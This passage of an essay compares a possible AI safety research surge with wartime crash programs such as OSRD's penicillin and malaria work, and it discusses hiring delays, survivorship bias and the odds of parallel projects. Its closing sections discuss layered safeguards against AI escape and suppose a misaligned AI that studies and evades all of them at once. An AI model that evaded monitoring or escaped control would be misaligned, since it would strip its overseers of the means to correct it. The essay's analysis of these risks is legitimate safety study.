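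A shared enemy may also help AI safety less than it helped wartime science. Fear of a German bomb pushed American physicists toward the government's goal of building one first. Fear of a foreign rival in AI pushes companies and governments to build more capable systems, work that competes with safety research for people and computers. An AI system that had visibly turned against its developers might unite people as Germany did, but by then it could be too late to start recruiting.

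### How fast could the US government hire?

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) is the most detailed study of what would happen if the US government suddenly needed outside AI experts. O'Brien and colleagues consider seven possible crises, including AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons designed with a model, and conclude that the government would need experts within days or weeks. In the full study, available from the Institute for Law & AI, they find that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, longer than the Rad Lab needed to get its first radar set working.

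Each of the most promising hiring routes has a serious limitation:

| Route | What it offers | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The expert's home institution can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Can bring in people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
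| Schedule A appointment | More freedom in what the person may do | No way to share the cost, so most experts would take a large pay cut |

Security clearances add more delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take from six months to more than a year. Most clearances require US citizenship, which rules out a large share of the AI experts working in the country. Past drug use rules out or discourages others. Experts who hold company stock may have to sell it for a job that lasts only a few weeks, and their employers may refuse to lend them because a crisis is when the company needs them most.

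Bush's organization had a similar problem with foreigners and partly worked around it. In 1940 he barred foreign-born scientists from the Uranium Committee, although Szilard, Fermi and other immigrants had done the most to alert the government. A committee member kept consulting two of them anyway, and in 1941 Bush put Fermi in charge of theoretical studies. A modern agency would have less flexibility because it must follow rules that did not exist when Bush was making his own.

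The study's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose experts and give them security clearances in advance, train them together in regular exercises, and call them up for short periods in a crisis. Like military reservists, they would be paid, and the law would protect their regular jobs. The other proposals include faster clearances, a new authority for hiring people from companies, and contracts that keep experts on call. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that any single measure would be enough, except possibly the corps.

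A reserve corps would remove months of paperwork, which is a good reason to create one. It would do much less to make a surge of newcomers productive, because its members are already experts. The study also focuses on responding to incidents already under way and leaves prevention to others. For a long alignment project, the government could avoid many of the hiring rules by paying universities and nonprofits to employ the recruits, as OSRD did. The recruits would still need access to the companies' most advanced models.

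### A longer warning, and perhaps more time

One could argue that the wartime comparison is too pessimistic about AI because AI safety has had far more warning than any project in the table. Alan Turing, who worked on Enigma at Bletchley Park, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. His colleague there, I. J. Good, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good wrote that more than sixty years ago, while even for Enigma the Allies had only about twelve years of warning.

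But Turing's warning was more like Szilard's 1933 idea of a chain reaction, which governments could have done little with before the discovery of fission. Turing and Good had no systems on which to test methods of control. If the useful warning began when language models started to show the failures that worried people, it has lasted only a few years, about as long as Britain had to develop radar before the war.

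AI safety has used those years better than the American government used 1939 to 1941. The field has research groups inside the main companies, a public institute in Britain that tests new models, and fellowships that train a few hundred newcomers a year. But it has less to hand over to a much larger group than wartime Britain had. British recruits started with a chain of working radar stations and a copy of the Enigma machine supplied by the Poles. Alignment researchers could give new recruits methods for reducing known failures and a large collection of tests, but no reliable way to tell whether a very capable system is safe.

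Unlike Bush, who couldn't delay the German army, organizers of an AI safety surge may also be able to postpone their deadline, since it depends partly on decisions by AI companies. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the last-minute pause that Irving described would last at least a few months.

A pause would help a late surge only if it were long enough. Suppose a government starts hiring on the first day of the pause, hiring takes three to six months, and each recruit then needs four months to finish a first project, as in the Anthropic fellowship. The first results would arrive after seven to ten months. A three-month pause would end before most recruits had started. Safety researchers already at the companies could use all three months, and so could colleagues who moved over from capabilities work, since they already know the models. A short pause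 therefore makes early recruitment more valuable, because only people already in place can use the extra time.

A longer pause would help newcomers more, but some alignment researchers doubt that time is enough. They expect that anyone studying how models work will learn to make them more capable before learning to control them, so safety research would bring the danger closer unless someone kept its results from being used to advance capabilities. They conclude that governments should stop development entirely and look for another route to the benefits of advanced AI. Their premise is uncertain, and some safety work, such as testing whether a model cheats, seems to do little for capabilities. But the possibility is still a reason for a project to decide who will see its results before it hires thousands of people to produce them.

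A slowdown also requires a kind of authority that wartime organizers didn't need. Roosevelt approved Bush's committee in less than ten minutes in June 1940, and he did not need Germany's consent. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and a government can directly restrain only the companies within its reach. If an agreement among rivals takes as long to negotiate as the uranium project took to get approved, the organizers will use up three years of warning before the pause begins.

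## Are the remembered wartime successes a fair sample?

Historians have traced the uranium project's slow start almost month by month, largely because the bomb eventually worked. Wartime projects that failed have attracted much less interest. Anyone who judges crash research by its famous results therefore risks survivorship bias.

Suppose a wartime agency runs 100 projects and 20 of them succeed. Decades later, people remember 16 of the 20 successes but only 4 of the 80 failures. Judging from the projects they remember, they would conclude that crash projects succeed 80 percent of the time, when the true rate was 20 percent.

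In general, if *s* is the share of projects that succeed, *a* is the chance that people remember a success and *b* is the chance that they remember a failure, then:

success rate among remembered projects = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The odds of success among remembered projects are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 4 and people are 16 times as likely to remember a success as a failure, so the remembered odds are 4 to 1. If 80 percent of remembered projects succeeded, the true success rate is 80 percent if people remember successes and failures equally well, 50 percent if they are four times as likely to remember successes, and 20 percent if they are 16 times as likely. Nobody knows *a*/*b* for the Second World War.

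Forgetting is one of several sources of bias in this sample. When choosing projects, organizers favored problems they thought scientists could solve in time, and participants wrote much of the history after the war.

### Choosing problems that looked solvable

Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war, so it had to be finished before the war ended. Gross and Sampat report that he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry because the bomb had "a better chance of being developed during this war." He thought advanced rockets were weapons for a later war. Germany began using a large rocket, the V-2, in September 1944, but too late to change the outcome, so his judgment holds up fairly well.

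OSRD kept selecting among projects after they had started. It wrote contracts for short periods, such as six months, and extended them if the work was going well. It sometimes backed research that was unlikely to succeed, such as fission, when the benefit might be enormous. But it mostly wanted applied research that would be useful soon.

It was sensible for OSRD to choose problems that a committee of experts had judged solvable in time, but this means that even a complete record of its projects, including every failure, would be a biased sample for predicting an AI safety surge. Bush could turn down advanced rocketry and still help win the war, whereas the organizers of a surge can't turn down alignment just because it looks too hard. They could choose the easier parts of it, such as fixing known failures, but someone would still have to judge whether the finished system was safe.

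### The malaria program

*War and Disease* (Tognotti, 2009), a review of a book by the historian Leo Slater, describes the wartime search for malaria drugs as medicine's equivalent of the Manhattan Project. Armies had relied on quinine, which comes from tree bark, and the United States lost nearly all its supply when Japan seized Java in 1942. The obvious substitute was atabrine, a German drug already on the American market. But the American version discolored the skin and upset the stomach, and soldiers were reluctant to take it.

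OSRD's medical committee put $5.5 million into malaria, more than into any other field of medicine. It supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. In the end, the troops used atabrine. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it, and by 1944 malaria had fallen sharply.

The best drug to come out of the program, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. German scientists had already made it in the 1930s but dropped it because early tests suggested it was too toxic for people. According to *Psychiatric effects of malaria and anti-malarial drugs*, the Americans investigated it only after the Allies invaded Tunisia and learned that French researchers there were testing a related drug. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment* recounts that by the early 1950s chloroquine was the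 preferred treatment for malaria worldwide.

Whether the malaria program counts as a success depends on what one wants to predict. It helped control malaria among the troops and eventually gave the world chloroquine, a very important drug. But it didn't get a new drug to the troops before the war ended, so someone who hopes that a surge will invent a new alignment method before a deadline should count it as a failure. Short summaries tend to omit this distinction. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists malaria treatments among the technologies that OSRD developed and that were key to the Allied victory. Gross and Sampat's longer account of OSRD, published the next year, explains that chloroquine came too late for the war.

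### Two ways to make penicillin

To get more penicillin, OSRD backed both growing it from mold and synthesizing it chemically. Chemists in Britain and America were optimistic about synthesis, and some promised results within months.

More than a thousand chemists worked on synthesizing penicillin, according to Corey and Roberts in *John Clark Sheehan*. They first had to determine the molecule's structure. Short (2021) recounts in *Antibacterial Warfare* that two Oxford biochemists identified its unusual ring structure in late 1943, but chemists at the drug company Merck could not confirm it. X-ray studies settled the question only in January 1945. By December 1945 nobody had a practical process, and the American government withdrew its support. John Sheehan, who had worked on penicillin at Merck during the war, began his own attempt in 1948 and completed the first synthesis in 1957.

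The companies growing penicillin from mold produced nearly 650 billion units in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so that month's output could treat about 650,000 people.

The wartime efforts to grow penicillin from mold and to synthesize it are close to a controlled comparison. Both had able people, government backing, the urgency of war and a clear goal. They differed mainly in what they already knew. The growers had a mold that made penicillin and needed to get more out of it, while the chemists spent most of the war unsure what they were trying to build. This is evidence against the idea that good management explains most of OSRD's success, but it doesn't rule it out, because the British and American teams also shared information poorly, which held back the synthesis.

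The synthesis project also provides direct evidence of survivorship bias. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, found that almost all of the many histories of penicillin neglected it. Their readers would have learned about penicillin's success but not about the thousand chemists who failed at a closely related task. Those chemists' work did help later chemists develop useful variants of penicillin, but only in the 1950s.

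### Other failures, famous and forgotten

The German uranium project is not evidence of how often crash programs fail, because it never became one. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, points out that the Germans explored the possibility of a bomb but never committed the people and resources needed to produce one. The project does show that able physicists with the same prewar science could end the war without a bomb. Lists of crash programs leave out efforts that stayed small, as this one did, and the American project might have been another if its early delays had lasted much longer.

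People remember some failed weapons, often because they are funny. Britain considered building an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp, and the United States worked on a bomb that would release bats carrying small incendiary devices over Japanese cities. Neither saw combat, and neither is more typical of wartime projects than the atomic bomb. The typical failure was probably something like a slightly better radio that never became reliable enough to issue, which few people would write about. The Mark 14 torpedo is a more ordinary failure that is still remembered, because the Navy went to war with it and later described its faults in an official history.

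### Who wrote the history?

Much of what historians know about OSRD comes from the people who ran it. Its executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, wrote its administrative history, and Bush and Conant published their own recollections. They had reasons to think well of the agency, but not all of their biases favored it. In his 1945 report to the president, Bush drew mainly negative lessons from OSRD because he worried that the government would try to manage scientists in peacetime.

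Journalists and politicians simplified the story further by working penicillin into tales of national inventiveness, according to the University of Oxford. Alexander Fleming, who noticed the mold's effect in 1928, became famous, while the people who turned penicillin into a usable drug faded from view. This makes the work look much quicker than it was. The Oxford team didn't report tests in mice until August 1940, and the Allies didn't have adequate stocks until 1944.

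Most of the Manhattan Project was engineering and construction, though people remember it as a triumph of science. By Wellerstein's figures, about 80 percent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the bomb material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos. An AI safety surge would be mostly research, at least at first, so the best-known precedent is less relevant than its reputation suggests.

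### Has anyone counted?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many wartime projects succeeded. The closest thing to a full list is Gross and Sampat's data on all of OSRD's contracts. The research produced nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents, 2,500 scientific articles and more than 10,000 technical reports, but these totals don't measure how many projects did what their organizers wanted. A typical contract called for research on a problem and a final report, so a contractor could fulfill it without making anything that worked. In their 2021 paper, Gross and Sampat say that researchers have yet to answer whether there are examples of failed crisis innovation programs.

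The record of ideas from the public is even less helpful. The government set up the National Inventors Council to collect these ideas, and the council had reviewed 29,300 by the time Time published *crackpot holiday*, an article on the odder ones, such as a bomb filled with skunk musk. The Army and Navy accepted some of the ideas and kept them secret. Cavicchi's *The Mystery of the Classified and Missing National Inventors Council (NIC) Files* describes an inventor who later went looking for his own submission. Even complete files would mostly contain suggestions, since few of them can have become projects.

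A historian could estimate OSRD's success rate by drawing 200 of its contracts at random and judging whether each led to anything that troops used before August 1945. The margin of error would be about seven percentage points, easily small enough to tell a success rate of 20 percent from one of 80 percent. Weighting the results by cost would also help, because MIT and the California Institute of Technology together received about 40 percent of OSRD's research money.

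### Crash programs since the war

Including later programs would also make the sample fairer. Wellerstein found in 2013 that almost every week someone called for a new Manhattan Project, for causes ranging from AIDS to nutritional supplements. People call for a new War on Cancer much less often. The United States launched that program in 1971. Wellerstein thinks it seems like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, but he adds that this may be unfair, since many cancers are now treatable.

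Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, was a much clearer success. The government announced it in May 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December.

| | War on Cancer | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Only partly, because cancer is many diseases | Yes, a safe vaccine against one virus |
| Fast feedback | Slow, since it can take years to learn whether patients live longer | Within months, from large trials |
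| Transferable knowledge | Limited, because biologists did not understand well how cells become cancerous | Strong, including earlier research on messenger RNA |
| Time to prepare | Decades, with no fixed deadline | Little after the outbreak, but years of earlier research |
| Result | Better treatments and much new knowledge, but no general cure | Effective vaccines in less than a year |

The War on Cancer had plenty of time and money but lacked the necessary knowledge. *Technology policy and global warming* (Mowery, Nelson and Martin) explains that Congress pressed for contracts with stated results and timetables in place of ordinary research grants. Neither the resources nor the contracts made up for the missing knowledge, because a timetable is of limited use when nobody knows which steps lead to a cure.

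Warp Speed's feedback was fast partly because the disaster was already under way. In the trial of Moderna's vaccine, 185 people in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 11 in a vaccinated group of about the same size. The researchers could collect that many cases in a few months only because the virus was spreading widely, and alignment researchers have no equivalent source of data that is safe.

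The two programs fit the four conditions so closely that hindsight may have shaped the ratings. Anyone filling in the table already knows how the programs turned out, and it is easy to decide afterward that a failed program had an unclear goal. In 1971, curing cancer may have sounded as clear a goal as landing on the moon. A better test would hide the results and have people rate many programs using only what was known at the start.

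American energy research is less famous than the wartime projects and went less well. Presidents from Richard Nixon to George W. Bush called for energy independence, but Mowery and colleagues judge the government's record on energy innovation relatively undistinguished. One reason is that funding followed the price of fuel. In 1992 dollars, the Department of Energy's research spending fell from more than $10 billion around 1980 to less than $6 billion by the mid-1980s. An AI safety surge could lose funding in a similar way if a frightening incident set it off and nothing terrible happened for the next two years.

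### When do wartime methods transfer?

Mowery and colleagues wrote their essay to argue against a Manhattan Project for climate change. The atomic bomb and the moon landing each needed one specific technical solution, and the government was effectively the only customer. Cleaner energy needs millions of buyers around the world to replace working equipment with something that may at first be more expensive and less reliable, and that engineers will have to keep improving for decades.

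Gross and Sampat largely agree, but think OSRD as a whole is a better model than the bomb project for some modern problems, because it pursued many goals for many users. In the pandemic, their example, Warp Speed produced vaccines, but no similar program covered tests, treatments, contact tracing or school safety. Researchers crowded into some topics and neglected others, and no agency sorted good evidence from bad. An AI safety project that put everyone on one promising method could leave similar gaps. Gross and Sampat also see limits to the OSRD model where users are scattered, politics is divided and private companies must implement the solutions.

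AI safety falls somewhere between the bomb and climate change. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a new safety method would need far fewer adopters than a new kind of power plant. But those companies compete with one another, and if a method made their models slower or less useful, they would have much more reason to resist it than the Army had to resist radar.

A government could make itself the customer by requiring companies to use certain methods, but it would have to know which methods to require. Britain tried something like this with medical research in the 1970s, when it moved a large part of the budget to the health department so officials could commission the work they needed. Mowery and colleagues report that the department lacked the expertise, and the government ended the arrangement in 1981.

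### Can a surge succeed if most of its projects fail?

A defender of the surge can accept that most wartime projects may have failed and reply that OSRD needed only some of them to succeed. It dropped two of its five methods of making bomb material, and the bomb project is still considered a success.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. If each of *n* independent projects has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5 percent chance each, 20 projects have a 64 percent chance of producing a solution, and 60 have a 95 percent chance. Gross and Sampat add that in a crisis, spending too much on research usually does far less harm than spending too little, so it can be worth paying several teams to work on the same problem. This is a good reason to fund a surge even if each project has poor odds.

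But the calculation assumes that all the projects are trying to solve the same problem. If the 20 projects work on 20 different problems, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 64 percent, but the chance of solving any particular problem is only 5 percent. OSRD could tolerate low odds on each project because many of its projects were substitutes for one another. Troops could use penicillin whether or not it came from mold, and they could take atabrine while researchers were still working on chloroquine. If survival depends on solving one particular alignment problem, a surge that solves a dozen others will not be enough.

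Putting every team on that one problem would help less than the formula suggests, because the teams' chances of success wouldn't be independent. The thousand penicillin chemists were all held back by not knowing the molecule's structure, and another thousand might not have solved that.

A portfolio also needs a reliable way to identify which approach works. Suppose researchers develop 20 alignment methods, only one of which works, and their test passes the good method 90 percent of the time and each bad one 10 percent of the time. On average, 0.9 good methods and 1.9 bad ones will pass, so only about a third of the methods that pass will work. A faulty test can also lead researchers to discard the best candidate, as the Germans did with chloroquine.

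Parallel projects can also hinder each other. They compete for the same experts, who were scarcer than money at OSRD. Drug companies reportedly hesitated to build factories to make penicillin by fermentation because a successful chemical synthesis might have made them worthless.

### Would several partial safeguards be enough?

Some researchers doubt that there is a single problem to solve. They would combine imperfect safeguards, such as training that makes misbehavior rarer, monitoring that catches much of what remains, limits on what a model can do without permission, and security that makes it hard for a model to escape. Irving's portfolio of research bets is a way to find a method that works, whereas these safeguards would all operate at once.

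As with combining several tests of a model, combining safeguards can appear to make failure very unlikely. If any one of four safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster, and each independently fails 30 percent of the time, all four fail together less than 1 percent of the time. But if all four must work, the chance of success is only 24 percent. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether the safeguards can cover for one another.

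The wartime effort against malaria is a good precedent for a surge that aims for several moderately good safeguards. The Army never got the new drug it wanted, but it had atabrine, which soldiers disliked, and OSRD's medical committee encouraged the wide use of the insecticide DDT against mosquitoes. Neither was perfect, but the troops still got much less malaria. A surge with this aim would also have more work that newcomers could do quickly, such as testing monitoring and security against known kinds of attack.

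A capable, misaligned AI system, however, might study the safeguards against it and look for a way around all of them at once, which mosquitoes did not do with the Army's defenses. The safeguards' failures would then be far from independent. The Army could also lose some soldiers to malaria every week and still win. Supporters of partial safeguards reply that the safeguards only have to hold against systems good enough to help with the remaining research, not against a superintelligence. That leaves open how long developers would be willing to stop at that level.
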